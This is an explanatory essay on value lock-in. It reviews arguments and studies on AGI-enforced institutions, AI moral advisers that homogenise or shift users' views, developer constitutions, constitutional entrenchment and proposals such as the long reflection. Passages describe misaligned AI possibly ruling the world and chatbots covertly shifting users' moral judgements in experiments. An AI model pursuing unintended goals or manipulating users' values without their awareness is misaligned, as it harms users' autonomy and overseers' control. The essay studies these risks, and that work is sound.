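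Hanson's examples are less worrying for a ruler who has no rivals. A firm changes partly because its staff leave and its competitors improve, and a world government of loyal machines would have neither problem. But the machines would have to be loyal, and researchers have not solved "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The AGI would not have to be much more capable than a human, and a government without competitors could accept slow and wasteful safety checks. It could also tolerate goals that were only roughly right. A ban on certain weapons, for example, could work without settling every borderline case.

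They admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Copies that check one another might also share a flaw that none of them can detect, in which case a majority vote would not help. If alignment fails altogether, they think it more likely that AI systems with unintended goals would end up ruling the world than that human life would go on as before.

### If careful thinkers would agree

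Perhaps every institution that kept thinking about ethics would eventually reach much the same conclusions, either because there are moral facts to discover or for some other reason. In that case, nobody could permanently fix a wide variety of values in institutions that kept reflecting. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to consider certain questions, and they hope there would be few of those.

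This is not very reassuring. A dictator who wanted to preserve his values would be likely to forbid such questions, and MacAskill points out that the dictator would never need to hear an opposing view. Convergence is also uncertain, since two institutions, like the two Noras, might keep disagreeing however long they thought.

### Deciding on behalf of the future

Other critics object to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser argues that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. MacAskill wants the future to have open-minded and exploratory values, but Schliesser replies that many people have closed-minded or cautious values, and that real respect for moral disagreement must include them. He had pointed out earlier that most of MacAskill's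 historical examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest, which he thinks should make anyone wary of trying to fix values at all. Hanson worries that a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values could end up fixing them itself.

MacAskill can reply that he would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in. In any case, whether someone else could fix the future's values does not depend on whether he has the right to shape it. A government trying to do this would not ask for consent either.

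One reader of Schliesser's post could easily believe that a bad political system might be stable, and thought his own state of Wisconsin had one, but he could not accept the step from "as far as I can predict" to "forever". His doubt is reasonable, and all the estimates about millions of years are speculative. But lock-in could do great harm in far less time. Virginia's sterilisation law lasted 50 years even though its opponents were free to campaign against it. If a government could keep such a law in force for 300 years, about twelve generations would live under it.

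## Do AI systems hold present-day morality in place, or change it?

A society's values could stop changing without anyone intending it if millions of people took moral advice from AI systems that repeated what most people already thought. Many people now discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing and pick up the moral views in it.

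### Machines that agree with their users

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that designers of moral machines face a dilemma, because encoding prevailing morality will slow moral progress but encoding a more progressive morality will cause other problems.

They define a moral machine as one that uses some internal representation of moral values to act or give advice. This includes a self-driving car that has to choose between hitting three adults and two children, but not a fire alarm, although a fire alarm does good. The car's designers might try to program only values that everyone accepts, such as human rights, but no accepted list of rights settles whether the car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. Designers therefore need more specific values, and they have a commercial reason to choose their customers'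 values, because people trust machines programmed with values like their own.

Kenward and Sinclair expect people to hand moral decisions over to AI systems, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to make medical decisions for them. People who do this often may lose the habit of deciding for themselves. They may also find the advice too comfortable, because most people profess better values than they live by, and a system that reflects ordinary behaviour can lead them to think they are doing enough. Most importantly, moral reformers will find it harder to reach people who take moral questions to an AI system. Reformers usually start as a minority and win people over through argument, example and sacrifice.

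This explains how a machine could slow moral progress, but not whether it would do so on balance. Kenward and Sinclair think it is enough to show that people will sometimes follow a machine when they might have listened to a progressive human, but people will sometimes follow it instead of a bigoted human too. For example, an adviser that reflected average British opinion in the 1820s would have seemed dangerously radical about slavery in South Carolina.

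Designers could instead give the machine better values than most people have. Kenward and Sinclair object that this would lack legitimacy, because the machine would reflect the outlook of a few engineers, while one that follows prevailing norms has a sort of democratic authority. They also predict that people would reject it, because people tend to resent anyone who seems morally superior and to discount the opinions of outsiders. The machine can't win people over by going to prison for its beliefs or setting an example to its neighbours, so it would have to rely on giving reasons, which Kenward and Sinclair consider one of the least effective ways to persuade anyone.

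The history of eugenics makes the dilemma worse. Suppose Edith, the social worker who came to support sterilisation, could have consulted a moral machine in 1937, when most Americans shared her view. A machine built to reflect public opinion would have endorsed sterilisation. One built by progressive engineers might well have endorsed it more strongly, since so many reformers supported it.

Kenward and Sinclair propose a minimal test, under which a change in values is progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a matching increase in human rights violations. They use it to argue that people need to care more about the environment. But many sets of values would pass it, so the engineers would still have to choose among them. Kenward and Sinclair also admit that they could not say how large the risk was, because few machines were making moral decisions in 2021.

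### What a target leaves out

Machines might also narrow people's values by turning them into explicit targets. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen called this process "value collapse" in 2020, and Ammann builds on his account.

People notice what they care about. When a school starts to rank students by their average grade, students and teachers pay more attention to whatever raises that average and less to wisdom, curiosity or civic duty, which grades hardly capture. Every explicit measure leaves something out, and people normally adjust it when they come across what is missing. But someone who looks only at what the measure covers is less likely to come across anything else, and so less likely to notice the measure's faults.

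Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. Suppose a firm sorts job applications with a checklist. A human reader might be struck by an unusual applicant and realise that the checklist was wrong about what the job needed. A program that applied the checklist perfectly would reject the applicant before anyone could notice the mistake. The same could happen in private life if people asked an assistant for hobbies and it suggested only what fitted their existing tastes. Such an assistant would not have suggested a second jazz concert to Daniel, who fell asleep at his first.

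Ammann accepts that explicit measures are often worth having, as when grades make it possible to compare students across subjects. Writing a standard down can also make it easier to change. Opponents of Virginia's sterilisation law could campaign to repeal a specific text, but the customs that kept John Newton comfortable in the slave trade were unwritten. The danger is probably greatest when nobody looks at the cases a target excludes.

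AI developers often rely on rather crude targets. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used people's preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce a complicated moral outlook to a choice between two answers. A rater who thinks both answers miss the point can't express that by choosing one. Ahmed and colleagues add that developers are replacing human raters with other AI models, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values in these systems.

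### An adviser that learns from its own advice

Developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this creates a feedback loop. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. Later models learn the same opinions from those users.

Their mathematical version has one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps receiving a little private evidence. The adviser combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Users think of the adviser as an independent source, but its answer is partly made of what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice.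 Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and is certain to reach it otherwise. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left-hand side is 4. Each time an opinion travels from the users to the adviser and back, it returns with four times the weight, while fresh evidence arrives only at a steady rate. Early accidents therefore swamp everything the users learn later. If both weights are 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.25, and the echoes die away.

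Adding users makes the left-hand side of the condition larger, but the condition may not be as easy to meet as it seems, because people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. As Qiu and colleagues note, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. The users in their model also never talk to one another or check the adviser's claims against other sources. If there are no moral facts, users have no private evidence that points towards a right answer, so the result would show how a society could get stuck on an early opinion, but not that the opinion was mistaken.

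The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both the adviser and 100 people with views on questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The characters repeatedly consulted the adviser and updated their views, which ended up clustered near one extreme on all four topics. But the researchers had told the characters how far to trust the adviser, and no new evidence entered the simulation, so the result mainly shows that the loop can occur in written exchanges as well as in a mathematical model.

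Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the less capable GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model, and each time the trend in variety turned downwards. They then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other influences. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the effects were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

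Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. The study also measured the topics people typed about, not their beliefs. A user who once asked about euthanasia, baptism and gun control, and now asks only about gun control, may have the same opinions as before.

### How wide is the advice?

A shared adviser would narrow people's views less if it offered the full range of human moral opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares language models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models largely matched human judgements when most people agreed, but relied on a narrower set of values when people disagreed. Prompting the models to consider more values greatly reduced this gap. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports a similar problem after comparing models with two international surveys.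 The models tended to rate practices as more acceptable than survey respondents did, and their ratings tended to vary less between cultures.

However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that different models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas. This disagreement could preserve some variety of opinion, as long as people do not all use the same one or two models.

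A model can also offer a narrower range of views than humanity as a whole but a wider range than a person's own family or town. Even a bland chatbot that summarised both sides would have helped Brisbane, the South Carolina preacher who could hardly find any abolitionist writing. So a model could introduce many people to new views while making the views of the whole population more uniform.

### Can a conversation change someone's morality?

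How much this matters depends on whether people change their moral views after talking to a model. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One version reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing someone, and the other reasoned about which action would produce the best overall outcome.

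In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all again on their own. From these answers, the researchers estimated how strongly each person was drawn to rules and to outcomes. Both models moved people in the expected direction. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in attachment to outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

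Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but one gap had shrunk by about two-fifths and the other by about a quarter. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Even so, the gaps that remained after two weeks were substantial.

The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a group who did not talk to a model. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, ranging from abortion rights to gun restrictions and compulsory military service. The rule-based model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which lowered their willingness to vote for all 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about doing something wrong than about failing to do something good, so they prefer the status quo. The outcome-based model had no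 such effect. These estimates cover only the effects that came through people's moral inclinations, so the models' total effect may have been different. But if the explanation is right, a model can change people's morality in a way that makes them more resistant to further change.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with 53 people, 47 of whom returned two weeks later. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Among those who returned, the average rating for acts the chatbot defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. For acts it condemned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though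 only 26 people had rated any act low enough to be included. Average ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The neutral condition doesn't fully control for this, because it mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's aim, because participants found it no more convincing than the neutral chatbot. This evidence is indirect, but if the conclusion is right, the chatbot's influence would fail most of the usual tests of legitimate value change.

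In a third study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against participants' judgements of whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and about a third of participants then reversed their judgement. But the study had no group who heard the same kind of argument from a human, so a person might have been just as persuasive.

Changing people's judgements is also easier than changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when real rewards were at stake. Similarly, Teng and colleagues found that their chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers. Someone may rate an act half a point less immoral without treating the person who did it any differently.

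The experiments count against Kenward and Sinclair's prediction that people would dismiss moral arguments from machines. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be less defensive with a machine because it seems to have no hidden motive. Neither they nor Teng and colleagues tested a machine that made its users feel morally inferior, so the prediction may still hold for preachy machines. The results also make the objection about legitimacy more serious, because who chooses a machine's values matters much more if people listen to it.

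Models can also change a society's morality and hold it in place at the same time. Suppose people's views on some question average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone consults a model whose own view is 6. If each conversation moves people a tenth of the way towards 6, and nothing else pushes them apart, then after ten conversations

average = 6 − 1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.65

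standard deviation = 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

The average view has hardly changed, but the spread of opinion has shrunk by about two-thirds. The minority views that a reformer might have started from are now much rarer.

### Learning the direction of moral change

One proposed remedy is to train models to expect moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained 18 language models on them, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These models stand in for the people of their time. Other researchers can use them to test whether an AI system can keep up with changing values, predict later ones, and avoid holding people back when people and the system influence each other.

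The researchers compared two approaches. In one, they retrained the AI on each century's values as that century arrived. In the other, they extended the trend from earlier centuries and trained the AI on the projected values. For example, if approval of a practice had fallen from 60% to 50% and then 40%, a simple projection for the next century would be 30%.

Neither keeping up with the present nor projection was clearly better. With one common training method, keeping up with the present scored 31.7 at predicting later values, and the more sophisticated of two kinds of projection scored 30.1. In the test of mutual influence, projection scored 39.0 and keeping up with the present scored 36.7. The simpler kind of projection usually did worse than one or both of the alternatives. The researchers describe these results as exploratory. Nearly all the documents were in English, and the historical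 models reflected the values of their centuries only to a limited extent.

The scoring has a deeper problem. It rewards an AI for getting closer to the values of later centuries, which treats later values as better, even though the researchers say they make no assumption about which direction counts as progress. A society whose values changed at random would provide equally good training data. Projecting past trends forward can also extend a mistake. In 1930, someone who had seen one American state after another adopt compulsory sterilisation would have predicted more of it. A system that moves in steps of a century would miss both the rise and fall of eugenics.

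Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, suggest improving moral reasoning instead of projecting its conclusions. They describe moral reasoning by its breadth (how many beings and interactions it considers) and its depth (how far it follows the consequences). People have limited time and attention, so they usually have to sacrifice one for the other. Kanwal and colleagues argue that an AI that copied human judgements would inherit these limits, and that designers should let its moral reasoning expand with its computing power.

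This could help with errors that come from overlooking someone. But their account measures progress against a fixed moral objective, which someone still has to choose. A plantation owner with unlimited computing power could choose one that gives no weight to the people he enslaved.

It is also hard to reward good moral reasoning without rewarding something that only resembles it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained by competing in moral arguments that it judged itself. The model became more decisive but also easier to sway, and the researchers concluded that training can make a model's moral decisions more consistent without making them better. This is close to what Nguyen's account would predict, since the training rewarded what was easy to measure.

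### Is a procedure any safer than a list of values?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually prove inadequate for a powerful and independent AI. Records of what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. AI also changes the world its designers wrote the values for. Suppose they train an assistant to get a user's consent before doing anything important. If users come to trust it like a close friend, they may agree to things they would have refused from a stranger. The assistant still gets consent in the sense its designers meant, but they never considered consent that comes from this kind of trust.

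One response is to give the AI a procedure for working out the right values, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Spizzirri replies that someone still has to choose and specify the procedure, that philosophers who favour such procedures disagree about which is correct, and that the same procedure may give different results once AI has changed the people who take part in it.

A fixed procedure usually leaves more room for change than a fixed verdict does. Virginia could repeal its sterilisation law because the legislature had the power to decide the matter. A rule that sterilisation must always be legal would have prevented the repeal.

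Spizzirri objects only to closed specifications, which have stopped responding to the world they govern. Regular retraining is not enough, because each new version is only a "fresher dead snapshot". In an open system, the AI's goals and the concepts it uses to understand them would keep changing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether this can be achieved, and that such a system might drift away from human values or be manipulated. But developers could watch for these problems and correct them, as adults do with a child's moral development.

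The comparison with a child offers limited reassurance, because a child doesn't talk to millions of people at once. If an open system learned its values from people who were also learning theirs from it, it would be part of the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, and constant updating would speed it up. To avoid this, the system would have to identify which of its users' opinions it had helped to create.

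### What developers say about revising their models' values

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company expects parts of the document to look mistaken in hindsight, perhaps deeply so, and says it intends to revise them. Anthropic does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the flaws of its makers or its time, and hopes Claude might come to understand some moral questions better than people do. But it wants Claude to behave conventionally by default, to express disagreement through argument and other legitimate means, and not to undermine human oversight. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, are absolute.

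This arrangement lets Claude reach new moral conclusions but makes it hard for Claude to impose them. If it works, a Claude convinced of something as harmful as eugenics could argue for it but not carry it out. The same restriction would apply if Claude had noticed a real moral catastrophe, so it would have to persuade people first.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and revises it from time to time. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their views with the Spec, and changed some passages as a result.

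Both companies therefore treat their models' values as open to revision, although by Spizzirri's standard each new version is only another snapshot. Kenward and Sinclair's worry about legitimacy also applies to the companies, because they decide when to revise and whose objections to accept. Consulting the public is a sensible response, but it may become less informative over time. If the people OpenAI consults have spent years discussing moral questions with ChatGPT, some of their answers will reflect the company's earlier choices.

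## Should any values be fixed, and how can the rest stay open to change?

Anthropic leaves most of Claude's values open to revision but makes a few prohibitions absolute. A society could do the same with its own values if it could work out which ones to hold fixed. The main reason to hold any fixed is that values can change for the worse.

### Drifting off the road

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers would keep their values, and he thinks values are already changing for the worse. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car, which can stay on the road if it isn't going too fast, the road isn't too winding and the steering responds quickly enough. Similarly, he thinks humanity stays on course if there are many different cultures, those with harmful customs die out, and neither customs nor surroundings change too fast.

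Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease destroyed those whose customs had gone wrong. Since then they have merged into a few hundred nations, and then into something close to a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change customs for reasons unrelated to survival. Technology still improves quickly because one firm can try something new by itself, but shared norms are hard for anyone to change alone, so he expects them to drift.

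He thinks the most plausible example is falling birth rates. If birth rates keep falling, small religious groups such as the Amish, whose population has been doubling every 20 years, could dominate the world in a few centuries. A group of one million that doubled every 20 years would reach about a billion after 200 years, as long as its birth rate held and its children stayed in the group.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives, but a culture can survive without being good, as slaveholding societies did for thousands of years. He can reply that a culture that dies out will not achieve anything else it cares about, but that makes survival necessary, not sufficient. His argument also doesn't support fixing today's values, since he thinks they are partly a product of drift. The remedies he considers include splitting the world into many insular groups and bringing back poverty, war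 and disease, and he admits that these would have serious drawbacks and might not work.

The traditionalist argument that customs contain knowledge no individual has is limited in a similar way. If customs contain this knowledge because many generations adjusted them, a society that made them permanent would stop the adjusting. The argument better supports changing customs slowly than making them permanent.

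### Protecting the power to correct mistakes

The institutions that let people undo a bad change are a stronger candidate for protection. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that democracy is valuable partly because it corrects errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. This fails if the winners can cancel the next election, so an open society may have to rule that out. Finnveden and his co-authors worry about permanent institutions, but they accept in *AGI and Lock-in* that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

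Germany has tried fixing some values in its constitution. The Weimar constitution let parliament change it with a two-thirds majority, and in March 1933 parliament used that power to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 therefore put some principles beyond the reach of any majority. Article 79 forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the country's division into federal states.

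Such a clause may not stop people willing to use force. In 1933 storm troopers stood in the hall during the vote, and the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. But the clause removes the legal route, and some judges and officials who would obey a lawful vote might refuse to obey a coup.

It has also left a good deal of room for moral change, because it fixes principles but not how they are applied. In 1957 the Constitutional Court upheld the law that made sex between men a crime. Parliament legalised it for men over 21 in 1969 and introduced same-sex marriage in 2017, and the wording about human dignity stayed the same throughout. But when a permanent clause is vague, whoever interprets it decides much of what it protects. In 1970 the court accepted an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them, with a body chosen by parliament reviewing the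 taps instead of the courts. Three of the eight judges thought this violated the protected principles.

Americans used the same device to protect slavery. The constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until then. In 1861, hoping to keep the Southern states in the Union, Congress passed an amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in any state. A few states ratified the amendment, but the Civil War began before enough had done so for it to take effect. The 1787 clause at least had an end date, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could.

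### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, who signed that ban as president, had argued in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that every law should have an end date. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not control it after death. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing a fortune from Genoa to spend on food and drink, on condition that the French would start paying interest 19 years later and continue for ever. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing.

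Thomas Jefferson derived the figure of 19 years from a French table of ages at death. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone, so he concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years.

Although the living can repeal a law they dislike, Jefferson argued that this is much harder than letting it lapse, because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. If laws expired automatically, as he proposed, those obstacles would hinder the people trying to keep an old law instead of those trying to get rid of it.

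Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called Jefferson's idea that laws should expire with each generation a great one, but doubted that it would work. He argued that a government revised so often would lose the respect that age inspires, and that if people could not agree on a replacement in time, they would have no government. If property laws expired, owners would have to fight to renew them, and property would lose value as the date approached. The dead also leave benefits, not only burdens. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion protects its descendants too, so it is fair for them to pay part of the debt.

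Madison's deepest objection was that if silence can never count as consent, people who come of age are not bound even by majority rule, since they never agreed to that either. Jefferson's proposal relies on the majority's right to decide for everyone. Jefferson also enslaved hundreds of people who belonged to the living generation and had no say in its laws.

Jefferson's rule would have helped some people and endangered others. Virginia's sterilisation law of 1924 would have expired in 1943. Legislators might well have renewed it then, but would have had to vote for it again in 1962. The amendment that abolished American slavery would have expired in 1884, and the one that protected Black men's right to vote in 1889, just as white politicians in the South were preparing to take that right away. End dates are therefore most dangerous for laws that protect people who will have few votes when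 the law comes up for renewal.

### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions do not last much longer than Jefferson wanted. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) reports that only half survive for more than 19 years, and the abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years since 1789. An earlier version of that paper (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) describes ambitious leaders as a principal threat, and wars and other crises as a further danger. It also finds that some design features can help a constitution last longer.

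Constitutions last longer in rich democracies. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada and found that they lasted 43 years on average. Those now in force are 105 years old on average, but that figure excludes the ones that were replaced, so a new constitution can't be expected to last as long. Jones also counted only replacements, not amendments. The American constitution has been in force since 1789, but its 27 amendments have changed much of what it permits.

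So far, fixing a value in law has meant making it hard to change for some decades, which has limited both the damage from mistakes and the protection for good laws. If machines could enforce a constitution indefinitely, a clause that was prudent when it might last 80 years could be reckless.

### When openness is worth the risk

Suppose a society scores its possible futures from 0 to 100. If it fixes its present values, the future will score 60. If it leaves them open, they will improve with probability *p*, and the future will score 90. Otherwise they will get worse, and it will score 20. The expected score of leaving them open is

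90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p*

This is more than 60 only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A society that thought improvement and decline equally likely should therefore fix its values.

Now suppose the society can protect only a minimum, such as free elections and a ban on slavery, and that this raises the bad outcome from 20 to 50. The expected score becomes

90*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 40*p*

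and openness is better than fixing everything once *p* is above 1/4.

The minimum helps so much because it always works and has no downside. If it had only a 50% chance of holding, the bad outcome would average 35, and *p* would have to be above 5/11, or about 0.45. If instead the minimum contained a moral mistake that lowered the good outcome to 80, *p* would have to be above 1/3, and a society more than 75% sure its values would improve would do better with no minimum.

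The calculation also leaves out that people who keep their values open can still lock them in later, but can't undo a permanent lock-in. This is a reason to wait, though a society whose values got worse while it waited might then lock in the worse ones.

The largest omission is whose values set the scale. A South Carolina planter in the 1820s could have scored slavery's survival in the South at 60, its spread across the continent at 90 and its abolition at 20. An abolitionist would have given nearly the opposite scores. They would also have disagreed about the minimum, since the planter would have wanted it to protect his property in slaves. Edith might have included the state's power to sterilise people to prevent hereditary disease. Doing the arithmetic correctly would not have shown any of them which scale was right.

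People with opposed moral standards can sometimes agree on minimum protections if neither side knows who will hold power later. A Catholic and a Protestant who each fear the other will win may both want a rule that the winner can't imprison the loser. But such a bargain protects only the people who take part in it, and slaveholders saw no need to bargain with the people they enslaved.

### Fixing how people decide

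Several proposals try to avoid the disagreement by fixing how people decide and leaving open what they decide. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society may stop a person from harming others, but may not coerce him for his own good or because his neighbours think his way of life is wrong. People are then free to publish their opinions and try what Mill called "experiments in living", and others can learn from the results.

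Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then reflect on what it really wants, and only then take bold and possibly irreversible steps, such as redesigning human biology. According to the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), the reflection might take tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to spread to the stars. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill of perhaps a million years.

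A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* explains why waiting so long could make sense, even though it seems absurd. The future could be so large that it would be worth waiting millennia to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, and permanently installing the values of 2025 could itself be a catastrophe. If civilisation lasted a billion years, a 10,000-year wait would take up only 0.001% of that time.

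MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate state of society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life. Planners of utopias have a bad record, and people who only solve one urgent problem at a time have no way to choose between, for example, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to be safe. So he suggests aiming for what would be useful to almost any society. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of options, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

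Goldstein and Salib object to MacAskill's more formal definition of viatopia, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of the best feasible future. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching exactly half. If failure would be worth nothing, the coup's expected value is 10% of the best feasible future's. Keeping democracy would certainly deliver 45%, which is far better but still falls short of viatopia. MacAskill does not say that people should maximise their chance of reaching viatopia, so the example mainly shows that the definition would make a bad target.

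### Is openness just one more fixed value?

MacAskill recognises a paradox in his aims. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A critic can say that he has simply chosen to make his own favourite value, openness, permanent.

Mill thought adults should be free to make their own mistakes, but he would not let a man sell himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give it up permanently. The same reasoning supports stopping a majority from voting to abolish elections. But it persuades only people who already value freedom, so the closed-minded and cautious people whom Schliesser defends would be living under a rule they had never accepted.

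Even so, fixing openness excludes much less than fixing a moral code. A religious community can live by strict obedience under Mill's rule as long as its members are free to leave, whereas Mill's followers could not live by their values at all under a permanent law of obedience. The community does lose the power to impose its way of life on everyone else, and it may have to let outsiders teach its children that they can leave.

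The long reflection fixes considerably more, since it also forbids many things people might want to do while others are thinking. Viatopia lies between the two. MacAskill wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which leaves room for people to change them with difficulty.

A procedure also needs rules about who takes part, and those rules can be badly wrong. If the Americans of 1789 had made their voting rules permanent, they would have excluded women and nearly all Black people forever. Even "one person, one vote" may need revision. Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could win an election by making copies of them. They suggest that a constitution might cap AI systems' total share of the vote or limit how fast they reproduce. Present-day rules contain no such limits, so a society that made its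 procedures permanent would also have to include a permanent way to amend them.

### Who would police the reflection?

Hanson objects that somebody would have to enforce the long reflection. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices push a society in the same direction, and within a few decades it has changed so much that going back would be extremely difficult. To prevent this for centuries, an authority would need much more control than it would need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe from catastrophe, but Hanson thinks stopping all irreversible change would require a world government.

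Economic growth makes the task even harder. Goldstein and Salib note that growth of 3% a year would make the economy more than 350 times larger in 200 years. People would have to either reflect during radical change or give up even modest growth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could make people worse at reasoning and at moral progress. The worry is plausible, since reliable contraception raised moral questions that a society without new inventions would never have had to face.

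Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world and come to think it right, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

In the discussion of Hanson's article, one defender answers that the authority would only have to forbid changes that are irreversible in principle. But somebody would still have to decide which changes those are, and another participant replies that almost anything short of extinction is reversible if people are willing to pay enough. Others accept that the regime would be grim but think the alternatives, such as extinction, are worse. That defence works only if a reflection would prevent those alternatives, whereas Ord's plan starts after humanity has already made itself safe.

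*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests starting with something much smaller. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month and then decide whether it needs another month. Or it might invite every country to a convention to write a constitution that lasts one year, after which they would renegotiate it. Each time, the people deciding would know more. Jacob Watts, a commenter, objects that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. MacAskill agrees that the pattern is similar, and presents his plan as a benign version of "lock-in escape velocity", the process by which a government uses each period in power to secure a longer one.

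The important difference may be what happens when people disagree. Suppose ten governments control a pause, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to end it. If all ten must agree to end it, the chance that it ends is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten must agree to continue it, the chance that it continues is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Jefferson's argument about laws applies here too. A pause that lapses unless people renew it is unlikely to become permanent by accident, although it may well end too soon.

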